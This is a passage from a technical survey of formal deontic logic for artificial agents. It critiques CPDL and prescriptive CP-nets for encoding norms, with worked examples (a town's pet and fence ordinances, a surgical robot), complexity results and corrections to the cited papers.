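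The repaired operator is weaker. Every variable that does not occur in q also has no effect on q, so the new definition keeps at least as many variables fixed and makes no more comparisons than the old one. Every formula that was obligatory remains so, and some others become obligatory. The other problems remain. Tautologies are still obligatory, and O(p ∧ q) still does not imply Op. The alarm and the sprinkler still conflict, since both affect whether a house has "an alarm or a sprinkler".

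### The gentle murderer

Forrester's puzzle, with k again for killing and h for killing gently, requires another change, because a CPDL model has to contain the impossible world where h is true and k is false. Loreggia and colleagues therefore introduce weak preference models, which can leave out impossible worlds. Three worlds remain, and they rank them like this:

no killing = gentle killing > ungentle killing

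In this model, killing is forbidden and killing gently is obligatory. SDL allows the step from Oh (killing gently is obligatory) to Ok (killing is obligatory), but CPDL does not, so Ok is false and there is no contradiction. The duties not to kill and to kill gently also do not combine into a duty to do both, since no world satisfies both. In weak models, duties combine only if every combination of the relevant variables is possible.

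The ranking itself is much less satisfactory, because it makes a gentle murder as good as no murder. This happens because O¬k compares only worlds that differ in k and agree on h. "No killing" and "ungentle killing" form such a pair, since h is false in both. "Gentle killing" would have to be compared with a world where h is true and k is false, but the model has no such world. "Do not kill" therefore applies only to ungentle killing.

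The tie is Loreggia and colleagues' own example, but their definitions also allow a worse ranking, which they do not discuss:

gentle killing > no killing > ungentle killing

Not killing is still better than killing ungently, so O¬k is true. Killing gently is still better than killing ungently, so Oh is true, and h still implies k. Every premise of the puzzle that held in the original model holds here too, but the best world is now one in which the agent kills gently. An agent that looked for the best world would therefore commit murder, despite an explicit prohibition on killing. Hansson's definition rules this out, because it makes O¬k true only if no killing occurs in any of the best worlds.

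Another problem is that Oh is true in every world, including the one where nobody kills, so an innocent person has an unconditional duty to kill gently. Loreggia and colleagues also consider the conditional form O(h | k), but it doesn't help here. Only the two worlds with a killing differ in h alone, so Oh and O(h | k) involve the same comparison.

The 2020 version has similar difficulties. There, Loreggia and colleagues write a gentle killing as k ∧ g, where g means acting gently. In full models, O¬k and O(k ∧ g) contradict each other, because O¬k ranks acting gently without killing above killing gently, and O(k ∧ g) reverses that order. Leaving out the world where someone acts gently without killing removes the contradiction. But O(k ∧ g) keeps neither variable fixed, so if k and g are the only variables, killing gently must be better than not killing. The later journal version allows this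 ranking but does not require it.

The 2020 paper also proposes combining O(k ∧ g | k) with Uk, which removes every world without a killing. O¬k is then true only because there are no such worlds left to compare with the others. The journal version requires an obligatory formula to be true in at least one world, which makes O¬k false there, so this solution no longer works.

A better solution is to keep g as a separate variable, return to the full models and use three norms: O¬k, O(g | k) and L(g | ¬k). The last one means that if you do not kill, it does not matter whether you act gently. These norms determine the whole ranking:

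1. By L(g | ¬k), the two worlds without a killing are equally good.
2. By O¬k, acting gently without killing is better than killing gently, so both worlds without a killing are better than a gentle killing.
3. By O(g | k), a gentle killing is better than an ungentle one.

This is the ranking most people would expect, and it gives innocent people no duty to kill gently. This suggests that the problem comes from the choice of variables more than from the ceteris paribus comparison. Von Wright assumed that the variables describe independent elementary states. "Killing" and "killing gently" are not independent, and once we leave out the impossible combination, some of the comparisons needed to express a norm are missing. Someone encoding norms for an agent should therefore look for variables that can vary independently, and check the resulting ranking if no such variables are available.

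### Computational complexity

Before giving norms to an agent, we need to know whether they can all be true together. This is the satisfiability problem, the problem of deciding whether a formula is true in some world of some model. Loreggia and colleagues solve it by translating CPDL into a logic that Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber developed in *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) to compare logics of action and games. That logic has no ranking of worlds. For each set of variables X, it has an operator that means "in some world that agrees with this one on X".

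The translation represents the ranking with extra variables, each of which means that the world has a particular level of utility. Oq then becomes a statement with two parts:

- q is true in some world.
- For every level k, if a world has utility k and q is false there, then every world that agrees with it on the variables outside q, and where q is true, has utility higher than k.

A further step translates the result into S5, a simple and well-understood modal logic. For a fixed number of variables, a program can decide satisfiability in S5 in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the formula's length. Loreggia and colleagues conclude that the same is true of CPDL, as long as the formulas after O and P contain no further deontic operators. Their conclusion also covers conditional norms and weak models.

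The restriction to a fixed number of variables matters because the number of possible rankings grows very quickly with the number of variables. Two variables give four worlds, which can be ranked in 75 ways if we allow ties. A program can check a formula against all 75 rankings, and doubling the length of the formula roughly doubles the work. With three variables there are 545,835 rankings. Mary's five variables give 32 worlds and more than 10⁴⁰ rankings. This number is still a constant in the theoretical sense, because it does not depend on the length of the formula, but no computer could try every ranking. The translation avoids listing the rankings, but it needs a utility level for every world and formulas that refer to every world, so its size also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

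Loreggia and colleagues describe this result inconsistently. In the accepted manuscript, they call the problem P-complete in the introduction and NP-complete in the conclusion. In the published abstract, they say that it is in NP. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and it includes everything in P. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

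The manuscript's proof shows that the problem is in P when the number of variables is fixed, but not that it is complete for P or NP. The abstract's claim is correct under the same restriction, because every problem in P is also in NP.

Without the restriction, the problem is at least as hard as any in NP, because every formula of propositional logic is also a formula of CPDL, and deciding whether such formulas are satisfiable is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. It may well be harder, since in the full models Uq is satisfiable exactly when q is a tautology, and most computer scientists believe that recognising tautologies is not in NP. Loreggia and colleagues hope to use SAT solvers, programs that often handle large propositional formulas quickly in practice. The polynomial bound does not guarantee that this will work for a legal code with hundreds of variables.

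Much of the difficulty in this logic comes from allowing complex formulas after O and P. Calegari and colleagues had already restricted their language to norms whose content is a single literal, so the smoke alarm rule, the tautologies and the equivalent formulas about fences cannot be duties in it. Loreggia and colleagues translate the corresponding part of CPDL into CP-nets.

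## Building a CP-net from a set of norms

The translation into CP-nets covers norms whose content is a single literal, such as "a fence" or "no dog". The condition can be empty, one literal, or several literals joined by "and". This restriction suits CP-nets because each row of a table compares the two values of one variable, as does a norm of this kind. Calegari and colleagues published one construction in 2020, and Loreggia and colleagues revised it in their 2022 paper on contrary-to-duty norms. They call the result a prescriptive CP-net.

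### The construction

The input is a list of obligations, O(q | p), and liberties, L(q | p). The net takes five steps to build:

1. Create one variable for each proposition.
2. For each norm, draw an arrow from every variable in its condition to the variable in its content.
3. For each obligation O(q | p), enter "q over ¬q" in the table for q's variable, in the row where p is true.
4. For each liberty L(q | p), enter a tie between q and ¬q in that row.
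5. Leave every other row blank.

Mary's five norms give the following tables.

| Variable | Given | Entry | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (no condition) | no dog over dog | O(¬d) |
| fence | dog | fence over no fence | O(f \| d) |
| fence | no dog | no fence over fence | O(¬f \| ¬d) |
| white | fence | white over not white | O(w \| f) |
| white | no fence | blank | none |
| cat | (no condition) | tie | L(c) |
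| bobcat | (no condition) | blank | none |

One arrow runs from the dog to the fence and another from the fence to its colour. The cat and the bobcat have no arrows.

If we consider only dogs and fences, the first three rows turn the four comparisons of von Wright's reading into improving flips. A house with a dog and no fence improves by gaining a fence, then by losing the dog, and then by losing the fence. These three flips form a chain through all four worlds, from worst to best:

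dog, no fence → dog, fence → no dog, fence → no dog, no fence

The fourth flip, removing the dog when there is no fence, goes from the worst world to the best, so it agrees with the chain. No flip leads to a world lower in the chain, so the net is consistent. Chisholm's sentences about Jones produce the same net with the variables renamed, and so does any duty that comes with one follow-up duty for those who comply and the opposite one for those who don't.

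Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, found the same pattern in a diner's preferences about soup and wine. They found that two small tables ranked all four dinners, and that a preference about a parent variable takes priority over one about its child. In Mary's town, the net therefore ranks a house with a dog and a fence below a house with a fence but no dog, although each violates just one norm.

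This priority can outweigh the number of violations. Suppose Mary also requires a warning sign at every house with a dog and bans such signs everywhere else. A house with a dog, a fence and a sign violates one norm. Without the dog, the same house violates two, because the fence and the sign are now banned. The net still ranks the house higher without the dog, because removing a dog is an improvement whatever else is true. A town that prefers a dog with a fence and a sign to a fence and a sign without a dog would have to write its ban on dogs differently.

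Boutilier and colleagues also prove that every CP-net whose arrows form no cycle has at least one ranking that satisfies it. They construct the ranking by choosing a variable without parents, here the dog, and placing all the worlds with its better value above all those with its worse value. They then repeat this within each group for the remaining variables. Their proof assumes complete tables, but we can fill any blank row with either preference and the proof then applies. A lawmaker who uses only obligations, avoids circular conditions and never requires opposite things in the same circumstances will therefore produce a consistent net. This guarantee does not extend to liberties.

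### Cats and bobcats

As Boutilier and colleagues explain, we can flip between tied values in both directions, but we cannot flip between values that a blank row leaves unranked. In Mary's town, any house with a cat therefore ties with the same house without one. No flip adds or removes a bobcat, so the 32 worlds form two groups of 16, one with bobcats and one without, and no chain of flips connects the groups.

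The net thus captures the distinction Calegari and colleagues draw between strong permission, which is a tie, and weak permission, which is the absence of any ranking.

Worlds can be incomparable even when the norms cover all the variables involved, so Loreggia and colleagues define two kinds of incomparability. Two worlds are strongly incomparable if no series of flips connects them, even if we ignore the direction of the flips. They are weakly incomparable if such a series exists but no chain of improvements leads from either world to the other. In their view, strong incomparability comes from a lack of information about some variable and can be hard to fix. Weak incomparability comes from a missing dependency between variables, which we can add.

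Loreggia and colleagues illustrate weak incomparability with the colour of the fence. Mary's net has a blank row for the colour when there is no fence, so it has two best worlds without a dog or a fence, one where "the fence is white" is true and one where it is false. (A fence that doesn't exist can't be white or blue, so it is easier to read the variable as the colour that any fence would have.) Removing a needless white fence improves a house, but leads only to the best world where "white" is true, so the net does not rank the house with the fence against the other best world. They suggest adding a liberty to choose any colour when there is no fence, L(w | ¬f). The two best worlds then tie, and the house with the needless fence ranks below both.

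However, adding a dependency does not always work. Suppose the town bans dogs and requires white houses. A white house with a dog and a blue house without one are then weakly incomparable, but the two tables have no blank rows left to fill. A chain of improvements from one house to the other would have to include either painting a white house blue or getting a dog, depending on the direction, and both changes make a house worse under the existing norms. To rank these houses, the town would have to decide whether dogs or paint matter more, which an ordinary CP-net cannot express. Boutilier and colleagues mention an extension called TCP-nets, which adds statements about the relative importance of variables.

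Strong incomparability is also easy to lose. Suppose Mary enacts one norm about bobcats, which bans them from houses with dogs. A flip now connects houses with a bobcat to houses without one, so the two groups of worlds join. John has no dog, so there is still no norm that applies to his bobcat, but his house with the bobcat and his house without it are now only weakly incomparable. Strong incomparability therefore identifies only matters that the town has never regulated in any circumstances. John would learn more from the row for bobcats in houses without dogs, which is still blank.

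### Liberties that other norms depend on

The reading of liberty as indifference works for cats because no other norm depends on them. It fails for many other liberties. Boutilier and colleagues give an abstract example of the problem, which is easy to restate as an ordinance. Imagine a more tolerant town with three norms:

- Residents may have a dog or not: L(d).
- If there is a dog, there must be a fence: O(f | d).
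- If there is no dog, there must be no fence: O(¬f | ¬d).

Anyone can comply with this ordinance, with or without a dog, but the net for it is inconsistent. By L(d), having both a dog and a fence ties with having only a fence. By O(¬f | ¬d), having neither is better than having only a fence. By L(d) again, having neither ties with having only a dog. By O(f | d), having both is better than having only a dog. Having both is therefore better than itself.

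Removing the third norm makes the net consistent but produces an unwanted duty. Having neither a dog nor a fence ties with having a dog and no fence. Both are worse than having a dog and a fence, which ties with having a fence and no dog. A fence is therefore better than no fence even without a dog, so everyone must have one. Similarly, if you may drive or walk, and must wear a seat belt if you drive, then you must also wear one if you walk. CPDL has this consequence too, because permitting two opposite things amounts to a tie between them.

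Boutilier and colleagues conclude that someone with such conditional preferences cannot be indifferent about the parent variable when all else is equal. They show that ties are safe if both tied values give the same preferences about every child variable. *Rank Pruning for Dominance Queries in CP-Nets* (2017), which extends a method for comparing worlds so that it covers nets with ties, assumes that its nets meet a condition of this kind. This is a severe restriction for norms, because the law often leaves people free to do something and then regulates how they do it.

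The town could leave the row for dogs blank, but dogs would then be only weakly permitted, like bobcats, even though the town has expressly allowed them. Boutilier and colleagues suggest merging the two variables into one with four values, or using a net with a cycle. With a merged variable, the town can rank "dog and fence" equally with "neither" and place both above the other two combinations. This is the intended ranking, but it no longer comes from separate norms about dogs and fences, and the purpose of the translation was to start from such norms.

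### From CP-nets to GCP-nets

In their CPDL paper, Loreggia and colleagues use CP-nets with indifference and fill every gap in the tables. The two ways they fill the gaps change the meaning of the norms.

For each obligation O(q | p), the construction also adds the opposite preference for the case where p is false. The norm "if there is a dog, there must be a fence" therefore also produces "if there is no dog, there must be no fence". The example of Mary does not reveal this problem because she has enacted both norms. But if a law forbids smoking in a car when a child is present, the construction would also require adults travelling without children to smoke.

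They also enter a tie for any variable that is not the content of any norm because, they say, everything not explicitly forbidden is permitted in their model, as in SDL. Bobcats then have the same status as cats. The justification is also wrong about CPDL, where Mary's norms neither forbid nor permit a fence until we know whether there is a dog.

The later paper avoids both problems by using GCP-nets. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) defines a GCP-net as a set of rules of the form "given p, prefer q to ¬q", where p does not mention q's variable. The rules need not cover every case, so the ban on smoking with a child in the car fills one row and leaves the other blank, and bobcats need no table.

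The rules may also conflict. Suppose Mary bans fences around houses with cats. A house with both a dog and a cat then has a duty to have a fence and a duty not to have one. The fence's table contains both preferences in the same row, so adding the fence counts as an improvement, and so does removing it. A GCP-net can represent this conflict but can't resolve it. The whole net counts as inconsistent, even though residents without pets are unaffected. To avoid this, Mary would have to write an exception into one of the two conditions.

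A net can be inconsistent even if every row contains exactly one preference. Goldsmith and colleagues give a two-variable example that can be read as the colours of two neighbouring houses. The second house must match the first, and the first must differ from the second. If both are white, the first should change, and the second should then change to match it. Repeating these two changes makes both houses white again. This cycle of improvements correctly shows that the two demands are incompatible.

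But a CP-net can have a cycle of arrows without a cycle of improvements. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner whose preferred wine depends on the dish (red with meat, white with fish) and whose preferred dish depends on the wine (meat with red, fish with white). Every sequence of improvements ends at one of the two matching dinners.

GCP-net rules express only strict preferences, but a prescriptive CP-net also needs ties to represent liberties. Loreggia and colleagues add ties to the GCP-net definition, which makes their nets GCP-nets with indifference, so results about GCP-nets do not automatically apply to them. Ties allow cycles that involve no contradiction, such as adding a cat and then removing it, so the definition of consistency should rule out only cycles that include at least one strict improvement.

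### Are the norms and the net equivalent?

Both papers claim that a net represents its norms exactly. In the CPDL paper, Loreggia and colleagues compare the net with the "minimal preference model", which satisfies the norms and adds as few constraints as possible. CPDL requires a complete ranking, so they treat any two worlds as tied if the norms do not compare them.

This works for their example, in which the norms rank the combinations of dogs and fences in a single order and the cats add only ties. It also works for two independent duties, which leave just one pair of worlds unranked, but it fails for three. Suppose the town bans dogs and requires white houses and trimmed hedges, and consider three households.

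| House | No dog | White | Hedge trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | yes | no | no |
| Bruno's | no | yes | no |
| Carla's | no | yes | yes |

Carla's house is better than Bruno's, because they differ only in the hedge. The norms do not compare Anna's house with either of the others, so it must tie with both. But then Bruno's and Carla's houses would also tie, which contradicts the norm about hedges.

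More than one complete ranking satisfies all three norms. One is based on the number of violations and places Carla's house above Anna's. Another is based first on the ban on dogs and places Anna's above Carla's. Every complete ranking adds some comparison that the norms do not require, and no single ranking adds the least. The minimal model in the paper's claim therefore does not exist for these norms.

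In the GCP-net paper, Loreggia and colleagues avoid this problem by letting worlds be incomparable. Their theorem is that the net generates the smallest order that satisfies the norms, meaning the one with only the comparisons that all such orders share. But they keep CPDL's original truth condition, under which O(q | p) is true as long as, given p, no world without q is at least as good as the same world with q.

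In a complete ranking, a world that is not at least as good as another must be worse, but this no longer follows if worlds can be incomparable. In an order that ranks no two different worlds, no world without a dog is at least as good as the same world with one, so dogs are obligatory. No world with a dog is at least as good as the same world without one either, so dogs are also forbidden. This order satisfies every norm in the language, including pairs that contradict each other. It is also the smallest possible order, so by the paper's definition it is the model of every set of norms. A net with even one obligation ranks some worlds above others, so the theorem is false as stated.

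The truth condition for permission has the same defect. It makes P(q | p) true if, given p, no world without q is better than the same world with q. Cats meet this condition because having a cat ties with not having one, and bobcats meet it because the town does not rank them. L(c) and L(b) are therefore both true, which removes the distinction between strong and weak permission, one of the main reasons for allowing incomparable worlds. Bobcats are also both obligatory and forbidden.

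The repair is simple because the CPDL paper already contains the condition the theorem needs. Loreggia and colleagues note there that obligation can be stated equivalently as a direct demand for strict preference, which is true for complete rankings. The proof in the GCP-net paper implicitly uses this direct version, so it should be the definition. Permission should likewise be defined directly, by requiring the world with q to be at least as good as the world without it.

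Under this definition, an order that ranks nothing satisfies no obligation and no permission. The table shows the effect on Mary's net.

| Norm | Original condition | Repaired condition |
|---|---|---|
| O(c), a cat is obligatory | false | false |
| L(c), a cat is optional | true | true |
| O(b), a bobcat is obligatory | true | false |
| O(¬b), a bobcat is forbidden | true | false |
| L(b), a bobcat is optional | true | false |

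With this change, the theorem holds for any consistent net. Each norm requires comparisons between worlds that differ in one variable, and these are exactly the flips that its entry in the table allows. Any order that satisfies the norms must include these flips and, because preference is transitive, all the chains they form. The order formed by these chains also satisfies the norms, unless some chain leads from the better world of a strict preference back to the worse one. In that case, the net is inconsistent and no order satisfies the norms. We can therefore test whether a set of norms can all be true together by checking whether its net is consistent.

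The repaired version also agrees with CPDL. If the net leaves two worlds unranked, some complete rankings that satisfy the norms put the first world higher and others put the second higher. So the net ranks one world above another exactly when every complete ranking that satisfies the norms does so, and a permission is therefore true in the net's order exactly when the norms entail it in CPDL. As a result, the ranking of worlds agrees with the usual legal test, which looks at what the norms entail, on both cats and bobcats. The net's advantage is that its tables show the difference.

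### One-sided permissions

Prescriptive CP-nets can express liberties but not permissions on their own. Loreggia and colleagues assume that every permission follows either from an obligation to do something or from a liberty to do it or not. This is often true, but an authority may permit something before deciding whether to require it. For example, a government might announce that customers may wear masks in banks, P(m), while still debating whether to make masks compulsory, which leaves P(¬m) undecided.

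There is also a technical reason, not mentioned in the paper, to leave out such permissions. The net's order can record that one option is better than another or that the two are equally good, but it cannot leave open which of these is correct. P(m) requires wearing a mask to be at least as good as not wearing one. If the order contains this comparison but not its reverse, wearing a mask is better by definition, and the permission becomes an obligation. A complete ranking could avoid this by making the two options tie, but that would also permit going without a mask, and the government has not yet decided whether to allow that.

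The CPDL paper includes one-sided permissions in its language and has this difficulty. Its version of Mary's ordinance contains only P(c), the permission to have a cat, but Loreggia and colleagues represent it as a tie between having a cat and not having one, which in effect replaces the permission with a liberty. This is harmless here because nobody in the town wants to make having a cat compulsory.

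### Disjunctive duties

The language also excludes duties to do one thing or another. Loreggia and colleagues say this does not really reduce what it can express, because two conditional duties can replace each one. In their example, Cattown now allows dogs if there is a fence or the dog is on a leash. With l for "the dog is on a leash", the two norms are O(l | d ∧ ¬f) and O(f | d ∧ ¬l). If there is a dog and no fence, the dog must be on a leash, and if there is a dog that is not on a leash, there must be a fence.

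These norms rank a fence alone and a leash alone above having neither. Each duty applies only when the other safeguard is missing, so no norm compares having both with any of these options, and the net does not rank having both above having neither. In CPDL, by contrast, a duty to have a fence or a leash would make all three ways of complying better than having neither.

Loreggia and colleagues mention that we can add permissions to do both if that is the intention. The net has no one-sided permissions, so these have to be liberties. They also have to be conditional, because an unconditional liberty to have a fence or not would contradict the duty to have one when the dog is off its leash. The liberties that work are L(l | d ∧ f) and L(f | d ∧ l), which make each safeguard optional once the other is in place. Having both then ties with a fence alone and with a leash alone, and all three are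 better than having neither. As a side effect, a fence alone ties with a leash alone, so the town can no longer leave open which safeguard is better.

In the example, the town also tolerates dogs, but Loreggia and colleagues' formula contains only the two duties. If we add the liberty L(d), the problem with seat belts and walkers returns, and households without a dog must also have a fence or a leash.

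The workaround also fails to remove the conflict between smoke alarms and sprinklers that arose in CPDL. It keeps the conditional that was compatible with the ban on sprinklers but adds a second one, "if there is no alarm, there must be a sprinkler". Under this second conditional, a house without an alarm is better if it has a sprinkler, but under the ban it is worse, so the norms are inconsistent again. Someone encoding the rule would have to guess which of its alternatives the town might later forbid.

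Each disjunctive duty also creates a cycle in the graph. In the dog example, one arrow runs from the fence to the leash and another runs back. These norms are consistent despite the cycle, like the diner's preferences about food and wine. But the proof of consistency only covers nets without cycles, so a town with many such duties would have to check its net for consistency after every change.

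## What can be computed from a CP-net of norms

An agent with a CP-net of norms can use it to find the best world still open to it, compare two worlds that each violate a norm, and check the norms for contradictions. Finding the best world is easy in most nets. The other two tasks range from easy to practically impossible, depending on how the norms refer to one another.

### Finding the best world

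Boutilier and colleagues find the best world with a procedure they call a forward sweep. The program lists the variables so that parents come before their children, then sets each variable in turn to its preferred value given its parents' values. A variable fixed by a fact keeps its value. The program visits each variable once, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of variables.

In Mary's town, with no facts fixed, the sweep gives no dog and then no fence. If a household has a dog and will keep it, the sweep gives a fence and then white paint. If the fence is a monument that nobody may remove, the sweep gives no dog and white paint. Boutilier and colleagues apply the procedure to a medical record with six parts, including scans and notes, where the best way to show one part depends on how the others are shown. Whenever a reader opens or hides a part, the program fixes the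 variable for that part and sweeps again to arrange the rest.

At a tie or a blank row, the sweep branches to follow both values. Mary's net has eight best worlds, because the cat, the bobcat and the colour of a missing fence can each take either value. The number of best worlds can grow exponentially, but finding each additional one takes only one more pass, and an agent may need just one best world.

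This extension can go wrong when a net has both ties and blank rows. If the tolerant town drops its ban on needless fences, the sweep returns a house with neither a dog nor a fence as one of the best worlds, but under the net's order everyone must have a fence. Only the sweep gives the answer the town wanted. An agent that used the sweep to choose its actions and the order to judge them would judge its own choice to be wrong.

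The sweep also needs a variable without parents to start from, so it cannot handle a cycle of arrows unless the facts break the cycle. Goldsmith and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether a net has any undominated world is NP-complete in general. Finally, the sweep requires that the facts fix individual variables. An agent choosing among a few complete plans must instead compare the worlds they lead to.

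### From facts and duties to new duties

Factual detachment derives an unconditional duty from a conditional duty and a fact, and it uses almost the same computation. Loreggia and colleagues describe this computation in their GCP-net paper. The program assigns the variables that the fact determines, keeps only the matching rows in the tables of their descendants, and repeats this down the graph. If the household has a dog, only the row that prefers a fence to no fence remains in the fence's table, so the household ought to have a fence.

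CPDL did not allow this step, because its unconditional duties had to hold across the whole ranking. The net allows it by setting aside all the worlds without a dog, so the new duty holds only given that there is a dog. This hides the ban on dogs, so a program that also has to report violations needs another pass to compare each variable's actual value with the row that applies. For a house with a dog and a blue fence, this pass finds violations of the ban on dogs and the rule about white paint.

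Loreggia and colleagues say factual detachment takes O(m) time in nets without cycles, where m appears to be the number of variables that the fact settles. This bound is too low if many norms depend on one fact. For example, if a hundred norms apply to houses with dogs, m is one, but the program must still update a hundred tables.

Deontic detachment derives Oq from Op and O(q | p). Loreggia and colleagues say that a net cannot capture it, because the step would amount to deleting the arrow from p to q. The net allows this only when q does not really depend on p, as when the norms include both O(q | p) and O(q | ¬p). Their explanation is about the graph, but the underlying reason is the same as in CPDL. If Jones stays at home, telling the neighbours is worse than not telling them.

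The best world still includes telling the neighbours. A sweep through Jones's net chooses going and then telling, so an agent that follows the sweep will plan to do both without deriving an unconditional duty to tell. If the agent's car breaks down and it cannot go, it holds that fact fixed, sweeps again and chooses not to tell them. An agent that had stored "tell them" as a separate duty might still do so. The failure of deontic detachment therefore does little harm when an agent is choosing actions, and it prevents some mistakes. It matters more to someone who wants a list of unconditional duties, because telling the neighbours will be missing from the list.

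### Comparing two violations

To show that one world is better than another, a program has to find a chain of improving flips from the worse world to the better one. The order of the flips can matter. Suppose we ask whether a house with a fence and no dog is better than a house with a dog and no fence. If the program starts from the worse house and removes the dog first, it reaches the best world, where no further improvement is possible, so it can't reach the house with a fence and no dog. It has to add the fence before removing the dog.

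If the graph is a tree, so that each variable has at most one parent, Boutilier and colleagues have an algorithm that never has to take back a step:

1. Start from the world that is supposed to be worse.
2. Set aside any variable at the bottom of the tree that already has its target value, and repeat until no more can go. If none are left, the answer is yes.
3. Among the remaining variables, find one that can improve while none of its descendants can. If there isn't one, the answer is no.
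4. Flip it and return to step 2.

In the example, the algorithm starts with the fence because it is lower in the tree than the dog. The algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of variables, since a parent may have to change back and forth to let its descendants change. Boutilier and colleagues describe a simple chain-shaped net in which even the shortest series of flips has quadratic length.

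Mary's net consists of separate trees, but a few more norms can change the type of graph. If the rule about fences also depended on cats, the fence would have two parents and the graph would be a polytree, which has no loop even if we ignore the direction of the arrows. If we then added a rule about warning signs that depended on both dogs and cats, the graph would have such a loop, but still at most one directed path between any two variables. If the rule about locking the gate depended on both the fence and the sign, there would be two directed paths from the dog to the gate.

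| Graph | Comparing two worlds | Checking consistency |
|---|---|---|
| tree | quadratic | always consistent |
| polytree | polynomial | always consistent |
| at most one directed path between any two variables | NP-complete | always consistent |
| any other graph without directed cycles | at least as hard as NP; exact class open in 2004 | always consistent |
| directed cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

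The results for acyclic graphs come from Boutilier and colleagues, and those for cyclic graphs from Goldsmith and colleagues. The comparison results for acyclic graphs apply when the variables are yes-or-no and there is a fixed limit on the number of parents. "Always consistent" applies when the norms include no liberties and never require opposite things in the same circumstances.

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. The bound for polytrees is 2^(2κ) × n^(2κ+3) steps, up to a constant factor, where n is the number of variables and κ is the largest number of parents any variable has. For twenty variables with at most two parents each, this formula gives about twenty billion steps.

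PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. It includes NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger. Goldsmith and colleagues prove their result by translating planning problems into preferences. In the planning language STRIPS, each action has preconditions and effects. They reduce every action to steps with a single effect, then turn a step such as "if you have the key, open the door" into the preference "given the key, an open door is better than a closed one". A plan for reaching the goal becomes a chain of improvements, so comparing worlds is at least as hard as planning. To prevent cycles in the plans, they add a counter that can rise to 2ⁿ − 1 before it stops. The comparison therefore stays PSPACE-complete even if we know that the net is consistent.

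The proof needs only rules whose conditions are literals joined by "and", which is also the form of the norms in a prescriptive CP-net. A list of ordinary-looking obligations can therefore encode any planning problem of this kind. Adding liberties does not move the problem to a higher complexity class, because a search only has to store the current world, the target world and whether it has made a strict improvement.

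Several shortcuts speed up the search in practice. In nets without cycles, once the variables at the bottom of the graph match the target, the search doesn't need to change them again. Boutilier and colleagues also suggest checking in advance whether each variable could change from its starting value to its target value, ignoring the order of the flips. This check settles many comparisons without a search. For example, no norm makes a blue house better than a white one, so no chain leads from a white house with a dog to a blue house without a dog, and the program can answer "no".

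An agent that only needs to put options in a defensible order can avoid the search. For each pair of worlds, it looks for a variable that differs between them while all its ancestors have the same values. The world with the worse value for that variable cannot dominate the other, so placing it lower never contradicts the net. Sorting m worlds this way takes time proportional to n × m². But Boutilier and colleagues prove this only for complete tables without ties, which excludes most prescriptive nets because they have blank rows. They suspect that the problem becomes hard without these restrictions.

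### Checking the norms for contradictions

The fastest test for contradictions compares pairs of norms. Two obligations conflict directly if they require opposite values of the same variable and their conditions can both be true. When the conditions are lists of literals, a program only has to check that no literal in one list is the negation of a literal in the other. This test finds the conflict between "a dog requires a fence" and "a cat requires no fence". It misses the case of the two neighbours, where repainting either house requires the other to be repainted, because each of their tables has no conflicts.

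To find contradictions of that sort, the program must look for a cycle of improvements among the worlds. If the net is small, it can build the whole graph of flips. Mary's five variables give 80 pairs of worlds that differ in one variable, and twenty variables give about ten million, which an ordinary computer can search. Fifty variables give almost 3 × 10¹⁶, which is too many for an ordinary computer to search.

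If all the norms are obligations, the program can often check small groups of variables separately. A group is a cluster if a path of arrows leads from each of its variables to every other. In any cycle of improvements, some cluster must change while all the variables above it stay the same, so that cluster has a cycle by itself. The program therefore only needs to check each cluster for cycles under every combination of values of its outside parents. The rule that dogs need a fence or a leash creates a cluster of two variables with one outside parent, the dog, and checking it involves only eight worlds. A legal code with hundreds of variables could be easy to check if its clusters are all this small. The argument fails when there are liberties, because a variable higher up whose values are tied can change back and forth without making the world worse, and a cycle can depend on those changes,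 as it did in the town that allowed dogs but regulated fences.

Calegari and colleagues wrote in 2020, and Loreggia and colleagues repeated in 2022, that comparing worlds and checking consistency can both be NP-complete in general, and that comparisons take linear time when the graph is a tree. Both claims understate the difficulty. Goldsmith and colleagues, whom both papers cite, prove that the two problems are PSPACE-complete. NP-completeness holds only for comparisons in certain acyclic nets, where consistency needs no test if the norms are compatible obligations. For comparisons in trees, the work the papers cite gives a quadratic-time method, and any method that writes out the chain of improvements sometimes needs quadratic time. The forward sweep does take linear time.

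For a town ordinance, the difference between linear and quadratic time hardly matters, but the difference between NP and PSPACE matters more. A program can translate any problem in NP into a propositional formula of manageable size and pass it to a SAT solver. No such translation exists for PSPACE-complete problems unless the two classes are equal. The chain that justifies a comparison may also be exponentially long, and then the agent could not show anyone its full reasoning.

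### When a duty outranks its own safeguard

A comparison can be easy to compute and still be wrong. Suppose a hospital gives a surgical robot three norms, where s stands for operating today and a for anaesthetising the patient:

- The robot must operate today: O(s).
- If it operates, it must anaesthetise the patient: O(a | s).
- If it does not operate, it must not anaesthetise the patient: O(¬a | ¬s).

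These norms have the same form as Jones's and produce the same kind of ranking:

operate with anaesthesia > operate without anaesthesia > do neither > anaesthetise only

Operating without anaesthesia ranks above neither operating nor giving anaesthesia, although each violates one norm. The first norm ranks these two worlds directly, because they differ only in whether the robot operates. The priority of parent variables over their children, which Boutilier and colleagues found in their dinner example, seemed reasonable in Mary's town, since having a dog is arguably worse than having a needless fence. Here it is disastrous, because if the hospital runs out of anaesthetic, the robot takes that fact as fixed, sweeps through the net and operates on a conscious patient.

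The hospital could make the duty to operate depend on anaesthesia as well, by replacing O(s) with O(s | a) and O(¬s | ¬a). Each variable is then a parent of the other, as when a diner wants red wine with meat and meat with red wine. The robot now does not operate without anaesthetic. But operating with anaesthetic and doing nothing are both undominated, so the net ranks neither above the other. A robot that never operates complies fully, so there is no longer a duty to operate today. Boutilier and colleagues note that a cycle makes all its variables equally important, which they think is seldom what people mean.

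Reversing the original arrow does not work either. With O(a), O(s | a) and O(¬s | ¬a), the robot will not operate on a conscious patient, but if the operating theatre is closed, it will anaesthetise the patient needlessly.

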